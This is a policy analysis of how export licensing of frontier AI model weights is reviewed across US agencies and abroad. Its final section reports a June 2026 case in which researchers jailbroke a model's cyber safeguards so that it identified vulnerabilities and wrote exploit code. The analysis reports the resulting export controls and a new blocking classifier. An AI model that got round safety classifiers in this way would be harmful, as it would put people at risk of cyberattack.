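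In Congress, the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can request any application, and the government must provide it. The committee can't disclose information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest. GAO can also see applications, but may disclose confidential details only to Congress. Since August 2025, Commerce has also had to report to two congressional committees on applications involving certain listed companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The U.S. Code's *Licensing* requires the report to name the applicant, the item and the end user and to give the decision. The Brazilian application would appear in the report only if it involved such a company.

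Sharing within the executive branch is easier. Departments that enforce export controls must exchange the licensing information they need for enforcement, except where sharing it would compromise investigations or their sources. Commerce may share information with other departments case by case. BIS also warns SNAP-R users in its privacy notice that other federal agencies may receive what they submit.

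Energy has trouble finding a Bona Fides report because of the obstacles GAO described, which come from the design of the computer systems and the way BIS grants access to them, not from confidentiality law. The law could matter more for an agency outside the usual group. If the reviewers wanted the Department of Health and Human Services to consider whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, Commerce would probably have to decide whether to share that particular application.

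### What would be in an application for weights?

No public document explains how these systems would handle an application to export a frontier model's weights. The table uses the Brazilian example and is inferred from how the systems handle other items.

| Information | Why it is sensitive | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| The parties, the destination and the planned use | Business confidentiality | SNAP-R, CUESS and USXPORTS |
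| The model's design, unpublished test results and the data center's security plan | Trade secrets | The same systems, if the developer agrees to submit it |
| BIS's report on the cloud company | Probably classified | The SharePoint site, or classified email during a dispute |
| Government tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Classified | A classified system approved for that level of secrecy |
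| The weights themselves | The developer's most valuable trade secret | None of these systems |

The developer would control much of the technical information. Reviewers could judge the risk of theft better with a detailed account of how the data center protects the weights, but that account would also be useful to a thief, and it would pass through an unclassified system and be available to officials in four departments. The developer might therefore prefer to describe its security in general terms and wait for questions, and the review clock would stop each time an agency asked for more information.

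Reviewers would not need the weights to read the application, just as they do not need a machine tool in their office to decide whether a company can export it. They might want to test the model, but uploading the weights to a government system would create another copy to protect. Running the tests on the developer's servers or in a secure facility would make more sense.

The government already plans to run tests of this kind, but separately from export licensing. The June 2, 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for a classified process to measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access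 to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system for new models, and it does not mention the officials who review export licenses.

In the Brazilian case, the results of those tests could be the best evidence of what a thief would gain from the weights. Defense would be best placed to get them because it includes the NSA. Commerce might learn something through its standards institute, which the order includes as a consultant. This part of the order does not name Energy or State and refers only to "other agencies, as appropriate". All four departments could therefore read the same application in USXPORTS while only one or two of them knew how the model had performed.

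There are two difficulties with sending the results to every reviewer. The SharePoint site is approved for information classified as secret, so it could not hold the results if the government classified them at a higher level. The developer may also have given access on the understanding that the government would use it only for the voluntary program. The order provides for limits on use and disclosure, and developers might stop volunteering if test results later became grounds for denying them a license.

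Important information may also reach the government outside an application. Commerce put Anthropic's models under license in June 2026 after an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to public reporting cited in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). If a similar warning arrived during the review of the Brazilian application, an official at Energy or State would not see it in USXPORTS unless someone entered it.

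## How does joint review work outside the United States?

In Britain, staff from the trade, foreign and defense ministries review export applications in the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) and use the same licensing systems. This avoids some of the American problem with scattered files, but a dissenting ministry has less formal power than a dissenting American agency because the trade ministry decides and the other two advise it. India uses a committee with no fixed membership, and Australia's defense department runs its licensing office.

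### Three ministries in one unit

Suppose the developer in the Brazilian example were based in London and needed a license to send its weights abroad. According to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), trade ministry staff would first sort the application. Technical specialists would check whether the item was on a control list, and an intelligence team would make further checks. Licensing officers would review the case and then consult the other departments.

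The foreign ministry considers matters such as sanctions, repression and the laws of war, and can ask British embassies for advice. The defense ministry asks whether anyone could use the item against British or allied forces. The two ministries jointly lead on diversion, the risk that the item ends up with an undesirable user. The energy ministry advises on chemical and nuclear exports. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on information security, advises on sensitive communications or computer technology. It would be an obvious body to ask whether the Brazilian data center could protect the weights.

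Britain's foreign and defense ministries assess each application against the eight published Strategic Export Licensing Criteria. A British adviser can rely on a broad risk named in the criteria, such as diversion or a threat to national security, while an American agency must cite a statute and a regulation. It would probably be easier for the British adviser to object to the Brazilian transfer on the grounds that thieves might copy the file.

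If an adviser recommends refusal, the trade ministry and the advisory departments meet to discuss the case. The government's flow chart of the process shows no vote or higher committee, and the trade secretary is legally responsible for granting or refusing the license. An applicant can appeal a refusal to a senior official who took no part in the original decision. ECJU finished 91 such appeals in 2025 and reversed 4 refusals. The flow chart shows no equivalent appeal for a ministry whose advice the trade ministry rejects. The secretaries of state for all three ministries put their names to the annual report, so a serious dispute would presumably reach them, but the report does not describe how they would settle it.

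The advisers have influence. ECJU refused 508 individual licenses in 2025, including some for deals between foreign countries, and 437 of those refusals cited the risk of diversion, on which the foreign and defense ministries lead. A better test of the trade ministry's power would be how often it grants a license against their advice, but the report does not count those cases.

### One file, two computer systems

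Exporters have applied online since 2007, originally through a system called SPIRE. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) is replacing SPIRE with LITE, which has handled most new applications since a wider launch in September 2024. The foreign ministry, the defense ministry and the intelligence agency GCHQ have access to application details through SPIRE or LITE, according to *Strategic export controls*, ECJU's statement on the sources of its statistics.

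That access covers "certain" applications, but according to the annual report, the foreign and defense ministries assess every application. Those not covered may be mostly applications that turn out to need no license, of which there were 2,865 in 2025.

The ministries can therefore read the exporter's filing in one place. ECJU's published descriptions do not make clear whether the ministries can also find intelligence about the foreign buyer there. If officials keep this intelligence in a separate classified system, a British adviser could have the same difficulty as an American official looking for a Bona Fides report.

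The latest figures, for January to March 2026, are in the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). ECJU made 2,705 decisions on standard individual export licenses, which let one exporter send specified items to a specified recipient. It issued 2,594, refused 110 (4 percent) and revoked 1. In all of 2025, it made 10,921 decisions and refused about 5 percent. The table shows how quickly ECJU closed applications in the first quarter of 2026.

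| | Target | LITE | SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed within 20 working days | 70% | 66% | 55% |
| Closed within 60 working days | 99% | 92% | 78% |
| Median time | None given | 16 days | 18 days |

Both systems stop counting days while ECJU waits for information from the exporter, but LITE also restarts the count when the exporter amends an application. A case that has gone back and forth for months can therefore look quick in LITE. Even so, ECJU has met its 60-day target in only two of the years since it introduced the target in 2013.

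The UK's Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) attributes the recent delays partly to the work of running two systems at once, and also cites sanctions and the growing complexity of its cases, particularly those involving dual-use goods. A first application to export frontier model weights would probably take longer than most.

### India's working group

India's control list is called SCOMET, for Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies. The trade ministry's Directorate General of Foreign Trade licenses most items on the list. The Department of Atomic Energy licenses nuclear materials and related items, and the defense ministry's production department licenses munitions.

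In India, an Inter-Ministerial Working Group at the Directorate General of Foreign Trade considers the applications. The directorate's *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2026) describes the group's members as representatives of other ministries, departments and organizations "as considered appropriate". An exporter can't tell from this who will review a particular case. But the directorate could presumably bring in an agency that understands AI without a rule change, whereas adding a voting member to the American committees would take a presidential order.

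The directorate forwards the online application to the members. For a first export, the file normally includes the item's technical specification, the purchase order and a diagram of the supply chain. Every company in that chain must also sign an end-user certificate. The members consider how credible the stated use is, whether the item could reach terrorists, and what export controls the receiving country has. Those controls would matter for weights, because a Brazilian recipient could send copies to a third country.

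Members have 30 days to send comments or say that they have no objection. If a member does not reply, the case goes to the working group, which normally meets once a month and decides as it thinks appropriate. In the United States, by contrast, a member that does not reply is treated as having no objection.

The group can defer a case. The chairman can then approve the license at once, but only if all the agencies concerned send comments and none of them disagree. The group confirms the approval at its next meeting. The handbook's rules for the group do not mention a vote or an appeal to ministers, so it is unclear whether the chairman could approve an export over the defense ministry's objection.

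India also has a simplified procedure for repeat orders of the same item to the same recipient, but it excludes software and technology. If India required a license to export model weights as either software or technology, a developer could not use the procedure to send the same file again, let alone an updated version.

### Speed and the power to block

On paper, Britain is the fastest for routine cases, with a target of 20 working days (about four weeks), compared with 39 calendar days for the first stages of an American review. Britain's longer target of 60 working days, or about 12 weeks, is close to the 90-day American limit. However, ECJU often misses these targets. India's 30-day comment period is similar to the American one, but a deferred case may have to wait for another monthly meeting, and the working group's rules set no final deadline.

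The American procedure, with its appeals up to the President, gives a dissenting department the most formal protection. A British defense secretary has no comparable procedure for challenging the trade secretary's decision. In India, one objecting ministry can at least stop the chairman from using the shortcut. That helps a ministry that wants more time to examine a new technology, but it also lets it delay an export without persuading anyone.

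Australia puts its defense ministry in charge through a regulator, Defence Export Controls, within the Department of Defence. The department's *Defence Export Controls* (2025), a set of answers to exporters' questions, explains that officials assess each application against criteria in the law. The defense minister personally decides applications involving Israel. The answers name no other department with a vote or a right of appeal. Americans who think Commerce has too much power might like this arrangement, but it has the same weakness, since the foreign or trade ministry could have a good objection and no formal way to press it.

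Because nobody can reliably recall model weights once they are exported, a right of appeal is worth some delay. The British system has a better way of sharing the application itself. A government could have both, since agencies can share an application without giving the trade ministry the final decision.

### Do foreign control lists cover model weights?

All of these procedures apply only when an exporter needs a license. No entry naming model weights turned up in the British, European Union or Indian material on controlled items, and the Australian answers do not mention weights either. Recent additions to the lists cover the hardware that runs models and the machines that make that hardware.

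In the EU, national authorities grant export licenses, but the member states share a list of dual-use items. The latest version took effect on November 20, 2026. It extends controls on powerful chips to a group of less powerful chips designed for data centers, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The European Commission's summary of the additions, reported in the Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, includes chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips but not model weights.

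Member states can also keep national lists, and other members can then require licenses for the same items. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the lists of Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Finland's list covers the graphics processors and similar chips used for AI, while the other two mainly cover chipmaking equipment and items such as quantum computers and surveillance systems. Lester mentions no entry for model weights in any of the three.

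Until recently, the EU mostly waited for international agreement before adding items to its dual-use control list. The main forum for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members, including Russia, must all agree to a change. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* says Russia has blocked updates since invading Ukraine in 2022. The British government reports, however, that 40 proposed changes won consensus in December 2025. The EU no longer relies on consensus there, and in 2025 it began adding items that its member states had agreed among themselves to control. It could presumably add model weights the same way if its member states agreed.

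Britain followed the EU's 2025 additions by replacing three national entries on sensitive emerging technologies with a new series in line with the European one, according to the UK Government's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), a notice to exporters. Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* gives a partial list of the European additions, in which the only new entry under computers is for quantum computers. The British government had also reviewed whether its controls were keeping up with emerging technologies. In 2025 its National Security Council agreed that the system was "agile and effective", and the conclusions in the annual report do not include a control on weights.

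The Government of India's *SCOMET List* (2025) has a category for emerging technologies that covers quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, chips above the performance threshold the EU adopted in 2025, and computers containing those chips. The category's software entries are for chipmaking and quantum equipment, and none describes a trained AI model.

More general entries could still apply to some models. India's munitions category includes software "specially designed or modified" for military offensive cyber operations and software for determining the effects of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A developer that fine-tuned a model for a military hacking unit might need a license to export the resulting weights. A general-purpose model would be hard to fit into the cyber operations entry, even if it was good at hacking, because its developer did not design it for that purpose. India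 also exempts software in the public domain, and this exemption would probably cover open weights.

The broadest rules depend on an item's intended use instead of its type. In Britain, an unlisted item needs a license if the exporter knows, suspects or has been told by the government that it is intended for weapons of mass destruction. A separate rule covers military uses in countries under an arms embargo and certain other listed destinations, including China. If the recipient is a military, police or intelligence service there, the rule applies once the government has informed the exporter. India's rule also covers unlisted items at risk of military use, and the handbook does not limit it to embargoed countries.

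Britain uses these powers regularly, citing the military rule in 194 refusals in 2025 and the rule on weapons of mass destruction in 34. But neither rule would normally cover a transfer to an ordinary cloud company in Brazil, so the London developer could probably send its weights without any ministry reviewing them.

If the developer had doubts about the cloud company, it could ask ECJU whether the government had concerns. ECJU answered 9,827 such enquiries in 2025 and sent 1,085 letters expressing concern about weapons of mass destruction or military use. In those letters, ECJU recommends that the exporter apply for a license. An application made after such a letter may be the most likely way for unlisted weights to come before the three ministries.

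## Can model weights be brought under export licensing?

The United States has already tried to control exports of model weights. BIS created a control-list entry for them (ECCN 4E091) in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026. The text is still a useful guide to what a future control might look like, because anyone drafting one will again have to decide which models to cover and which recipients to trust. The government has other legal powers over weights, but only some would lead to review of applications by Defense, Energy and State.

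### Which weights the entry covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security applied ECCN 4E091 to the "parameters" of an AI model, meaning any value learned during training, if the training had taken at least 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take almost four months to reach the threshold. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

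BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's capability, noting that more computation generally produces a better model for a given architecture. It set the threshold high because weights of less heavily trained models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a license requirement would have done little to limit access. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability as they appeared.

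The amount of training may be a poor stand-in for one of the dangers BIS described, a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help a non-expert make a weapon. Such a specialist model might need far less training than a general-purpose chatbot, in which case the entry would not have covered it.

The entry excluded published weights and some closed ones. BIS excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model, judged by a range of widely used benchmarks. It reasoned that nobody has much incentive to steal a model when a better one is free. The government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were to determine which published model was the most capable. Developers could also ask BIS to confirm that this exclusion applied to their model, according to the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025),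 from the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

This exclusion raised the threshold as open models improved. However, it compared models by the number of operations used to train them, so a developer with an unusually efficient method could have trained a closed model that was better than any open one and still fell below the threshold.

The remaining exclusion was for private models built on open weights. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, a developer could add up to 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher, and keep the resulting model private without making it subject to export controls.

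Three hypothetical models show how the tests worked together. Suppose the most capable published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and matching it would take the same number.

| Model | How its developer trained it | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | From scratch with 5 × 10^26 operations; weights kept private | Yes. It is above both 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 |
| Birch | From scratch with 1.5 × 10^26 operations; weights kept private | No. It is above 10^26 but below the level of the best open model |
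| Cedar | From the best open model, with 1.5 × 10^25 further operations; new weights kept private | No. The further training is below 10 percent of 2 × 10^26, which is 2 × 10^25 |

If Cedar's developer had added 5 × 10^25 operations instead, the further training would have exceeded the allowance. The total of 2.5 × 10^26 would also have exceeded the level of the best open model, so the entry would have covered Cedar.

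The percentage allowance could have become very large. If someone published a model trained with 10^27 operations, a developer could have privately added another 10^26 without a license, which equals the original threshold for an entire frontier model. BIS may have thought this a distant problem. It knew of no open model above 10^26 in January 2025, and Mondaq reports that BIS did not believe any existing model, open or closed, met the criteria for control.

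### Who would have had to apply

BIS required a license to send covered weights to any country, citing regional stability, one of the standard reasons for control under the EAR. It created a license exception for companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 partner destinations, which include Britain, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights without applying for a license, except in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, as long as the storage facility met certain security requirements.

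For companies headquartered anywhere else, the reviewing agencies would have started from a presumption of denial. This is weaker than a ban, but it leaves the applicant to persuade the agencies that they should grant a license. BIS justified this strict policy partly by the harm a single leak could do, since a terrorist group that obtained one copy might have the model's full abilities permanently.

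BIS was not entirely consistent about how widely the presumption of denial applied. In one passage of its explanation, it said it would apply the presumption to every application involving these weights, but in another it said applications for the partner destinations would get a presumption of approval. The regulation itself applied the presumption of denial only to end users headquartered outside the listed destinations.

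In the Brazilian example, the developer would have had to apply for a license if a Brazilian company owned the data center, and the reviewers would have leaned toward denial. The developer would not have had to apply if the owner was an American company that met the security requirements. Since American developers could store their weights abroad with American cloud companies, Defense, Energy and State might never have reviewed most of the transfers those developers wanted to make.

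The choice of partners was also open to criticism. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* points out that the favored group left out Israel, Iceland and much of Eastern Europe. Although Poland is a NATO ally, a Polish cloud company would have faced the same presumption of denial as a Brazilian one.

The deemed-export waiver covered only "permanent regular employees" and also depended on where the employer had its headquarters. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a San Francisco laboratory could have worked with the weights without a license. An Indian company's laboratory in Boston would have needed a license to share the weights with its own Indian engineers, and a short-term visitor at the San Francisco laboratory might also have needed one.

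### Weights trained abroad on American chips

Developers could otherwise avoid an American license requirement by training their models in another country, so BIS extended the control with a foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under US law if they were made with American technology. Earlier rules of this kind covered, for example, foreign chips made with American equipment.

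BIS treated model weights as a product of the data center that made them. If a data center abroad contained advanced chips subject to US controls, any weights it produced that met the 4E091 criteria were subject to the EAR wherever they went next. A French laboratory that trained Alder in Paris on such chips would have needed US government permission to send it to a Brazilian company. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, BIS also included fine-tuned or compressed foreign weights.

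The same rule affected Chinese companies that rent computing power. Suppose one of them had trained Alder on a rented cluster in Malaysia. The training would not have required a license under this rule, but sending the weights to China would have, and BIS would presumably have denied one. BIS told cloud providers to treat such a customer as a warning sign. Providers were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, either apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning sign risked aiding a violation.

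*Throwing Away The Toaster* argues that this guidance effectively restricted cloud training for Chinese AI companies, and that the gap reopened when BIS abandoned the rule. The November 2026 controls on data centers close much of that gap by restricting the chips, but they do not make weights trained on those chips subject to American law.

### Withdrawal by press release

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to start complying. On May 13, the new administration announced it would rescind and replace the rule and BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Several prominent American technology companies had publicly criticized the rule, though other AI companies had supported it.

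The formal repeal took another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent the White House a rule to rescind parts of the framework on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later. Entry 4E091 therefore stayed in the regulations, although BIS acted as if it had been repealed.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked GAO whether a BIS press release announcing that the agency would ignore one of its own rules was itself a rule that had to be sent to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress then has a limited period in which it can use special procedures to disapprove the rule.

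GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) considered the two announcements in the press release separately. GAO agreed with Commerce that Congress could not yet review the planned rescission, because it was only a plan. But it found that Congress could review the decision not to enforce, because that decision was definite, applied to every exporter and had already taken effect.

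Commerce replied that it was only using its discretion over enforcement, as agencies routinely do. GAO accepted that agencies can do this when the underlying duties remain. When the Education Department eased the penalties for missed student loan payments for a year, for example, borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. Commerce had gone further by suspending the license requirement altogether. It had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to argue that the decision changed little for companies.

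GAO's reasoning is convincing, but it had little practical effect. BIS kept its policy of not enforcing the rule, and the main consequence was legal uncertainty for exporters. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since it was still legally in force and the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A developer that sent Alder to Brazil in June 2026 would have been breaking the rule, even though BIS had promised not to enforce it.

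The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote, according to WilmerHale. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the main deletions, including the 4E091 entry, the foreign direct product rule for weights and the license exception for partner destinations. The rule contains no replacement control on weights, but it could still change because BIS is accepting comments until January 2027.

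### Are weights technology or software?

ECRA lets the government control commodities, software and technology, so a license requirement for weights is lawful only if they belong to one of those categories. BIS classified them as technology in 2025. Its account of how models work supports that choice, since someone who copies a model's architecture and code without the trained weights gets meaningless output. In that sense, the weights are information necessary to use the model, as the EAR's definition of technology requires.

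The objection to classifying weights as technology is that the term normally means know-how, such as a blueprint that teaches an engineer how to build a pump. Nobody learns how to do anything by reading a trillion numbers. Weights look more like a working part of the program than a guide to using it. If any file that a program needs to run counts as technology, then so do the maps in a car's navigation system.

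Calling weights software has a different problem, which is that they contain no instructions. The EAR defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. BIS called the whole model a software program, which is reasonable, but a developer can send the weights without the code, and the recipient may already have suitable code from a public source.

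The technology argument is the better of the two. The navigation maps are a less serious problem than they seem, because most technology under the EAR needs no license for most destinations, and a broad definition does little harm if the control list then restricts only the few items that matter. BIS also named and defined "parameters" in 4E091 itself, so the entry does not depend on the general definition. A future entry could do the same under either heading.

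A company that argued in court that weights fit none of the three categories, and so fall outside ECRA, would probably lose. Weights are valuable technical information in a file, and it would be odd if Congress had covered the code that runs a model and the manual that explains it but not the weights themselves. The company would also have difficulty getting a court to consider the argument at all, because ECRA exempts export control decisions from most of the ordinary law under which companies challenge agencies.

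In November, WilmerHale raised doubts about BIS's authority over renting out computing power, where the customer never receives the chips. When a developer sends weights to Brazil, a file crosses the border, which is much closer to an ordinary export.

Whether weights are classified as software or technology matters more for a laboratory's staff than for the interagency review. An application to send weights abroad would go to the same departments either way. But if weights were software in the form of object code, the deemed-export rule would not apply, and a laboratory could give them to a foreign employee in California without a license. The rule would apply if they were technology, but it would be hard to define what counts as a release. An engineer may use a model every day without opening the file of weights, which would be unintelligible anyway. A sensible rule would depend on whether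 the employee can copy the file, since the risk lies in copying.

### Controls on particular users and uses

Weights that are subject to the EAR come under its rules on dangerous users and uses even if they have no control-list entry of their own. An exporter needs a license to send almost anything to a party on the Entity List if the listing covers all items, as many do. It also needs a license for any item that it knows will help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, though this rule varies somewhat by country. Any item going to military intelligence services in China, Russia and several other countries needs a license too. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by choosing not to ask.

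These rules leave gaps. The EAR's general rule on military users in China has traditionally covered only a set list of items, which would not include weights that have no entry. The British rule also covers unlisted items. Sending weights to an ordinary Brazilian cloud company triggers none of the rules, even if the company's security is so poor that a Chinese intelligence service could steal them.

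Applications under these rules would reach Defense, Energy and State in the normal way, but there would be few of them. A developer that knows its customer is designing a biological weapon will presumably refuse the sale instead of applying for a license. The agencies would mostly see marginal cases, such as a listed company that wants a model for its customer service department.

BIS can cover some of the cases these rules miss with an is-informed letter. Many of the rules let it tell a company that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use and now needs a license. In August 2022 BIS used such letters to restrict exports of Nvidia's and AMD's most advanced AI chips to China, and it published general rules that October. It used a letter for Anthropic's models in June 2026. The November 2026 rule gives BIS another power to send these letters, but for advanced chips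 and related items going to data centers, not weights.

Letters are fast, and Defense, Energy and State can review the license applications that result, but they have no right to review the letters themselves. Congress might not see the letters either. As GAO explained in its decision on the press release, the Congressional Review Act exempts rules that are addressed to an identified party and based on that party's particular circumstances, and a letter to one developer would probably qualify.

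The drawback is that a letter binds only the company that receives it. If two developers have equally capable models and BIS writes to one of them, the other can keep exporting. BIS could write to both, but if it writes to every developer with a comparable model, it has in effect made a general rule without publishing it.

### Temporary controls on new technology

The government could also use ECRA's process for emerging and foundational technologies. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would slow the technology's spread. They must also let the public comment. Commerce can then use interim controls, including a letter to a particular company, before it publishes a full regulation.

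Frontier weights could plausibly be controlled under ECRA's provision for emerging and foundational technologies. BIS did not use this power for 4E091, which it justified on grounds of regional stability. If BIS did use it, the agencies would receive license applications. The chair of the Operating Committee could still decide disputes alone, although ECRA permits a majority vote for this category. Identifying a technology is slow, however, and interim controls save time only after identification is complete. Open-weight models would also complicate the assessment, because officials would have to explain how controlling closed weights slows the spread of abilities that are available for free.

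A quicker option is the 0Y521 series, a set of temporary entries that BIS created in 2012 for items that no existing entry describes. Commerce can add an item if Defense and State agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies controlling it. The "Y" stands for the letter that marks the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. An entry lasts for a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent one.

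BIS has used this series for AI before, in January 2020, when it added software for training a neural network to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images and required a license for every destination except Canada. The narrow entry described the software by its functions instead of the amount of computation used to train it. That approach would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which can perform a very wide range of tasks.

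0Y521 would probably give the reviewing agencies more applications, sooner, than any other existing route. It would cover every developer with a qualifying model and nearly every destination, and would involve Defense and State before the first application arrived. The one-year limit would also force officials to reconsider a technical threshold that might already be out of date.

BIS could also write a new permanent entry, since ECRA authorizes Commerce to maintain the control list and require licenses for items on it. BIS could do this quickly through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It issued both the 2025 rule and its 2026 replacement this way. The lack of an entry is therefore a policy choice that a later administration could reverse within weeks if it had a draft ready.

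### Emergency powers and arms export rules

The President could act without ECRA by declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The government ran its whole dual-use export control system on these powers for most of the time between 1994 and 2018, so they can support export licensing.

Congress has barred presidents from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, with some exceptions for items that other export laws control. In 2020, federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for this reason. A developer could challenge restrictions on model weights in court by arguing that they are informational material too. The argument is weaker for a closed model that the developer guards as a trade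 secret than for one it wants to publish.

The wording of the President's order would determine whether Defense, Energy and State saw any applications. If he told Commerce to license the weights under the EAR, the usual interagency procedure could apply. If he gave the job to Treasury, which runs most American sanctions, companies would apply there instead. The 1995 order on interagency review covers only applications to Commerce, so the other departments would have no automatic right to review applications to Treasury and no Operating Committee to settle disagreements.

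Weights developed for military use may come under a separate system. The State Department licenses exports of weapons and related software and technical data under the Arms Export Control Act, using the US Munitions List. If a contractor fine-tuned a model to select targets for a missile, the resulting weights could fall under that list even if the original model needed no license. A general-purpose model would not normally be covered just because soldiers find it useful.

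Applications for such weights would go to the State Department, which often asks the Defense Department for its view. Commerce would have no vote, and no department could appeal to ACEP. This may suit a targeting system, which has few commercial uses, but it would be a poor way to review the model that the Brazilian cloud company wants, which might both write software for a bank and explain virology to students.

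## What happened when two frontier models were put under license in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the fastest of these tools, an is-informed letter, on two models from the San Francisco AI company Anthropic. The letter required a license before any foreign person could use the models, even though ordinary users never receive the weights. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone and negotiated with officials for two and a half weeks until Commerce lifted the requirement. Defense, Energy and State did not formally review the letter before Commerce sent it.

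### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

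Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the disagreement over how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws.

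Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Until further notice, the company needed an individual license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. A foreign person is an organization incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement covered a lawyer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign researchers. Lutnick explained how to apply for a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a general risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but gave no supporting facts.

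Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, who did not need a license. Its older models stayed online. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model it had made available to hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to other developers would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

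Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The government has published no technical evidence, so the public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious this jailbreak was. Officials may still have been right to worry about what Mythos 5 could do without safeguards, since Anthropic itself describes the model as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

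### How Commerce lifted the requirement

Lutnick changed the requirement twice, again by letter. On June 26 he exempted a list of organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. On June 30 he lifted the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

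| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for every foreign person and every destination | Same as Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | Listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees exempt | No change |
| June 30 | Requirement lifted | Requirement lifted |

The June 26 exemption had less legal effect than it seems. An American hospital is not a foreign person, so its American staff could already have used Mythos 5 in the United States without a license. The exemption mattered because the hospital no longer had to separate its foreign staff from the rest. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

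Before Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. The company says this classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. However, it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

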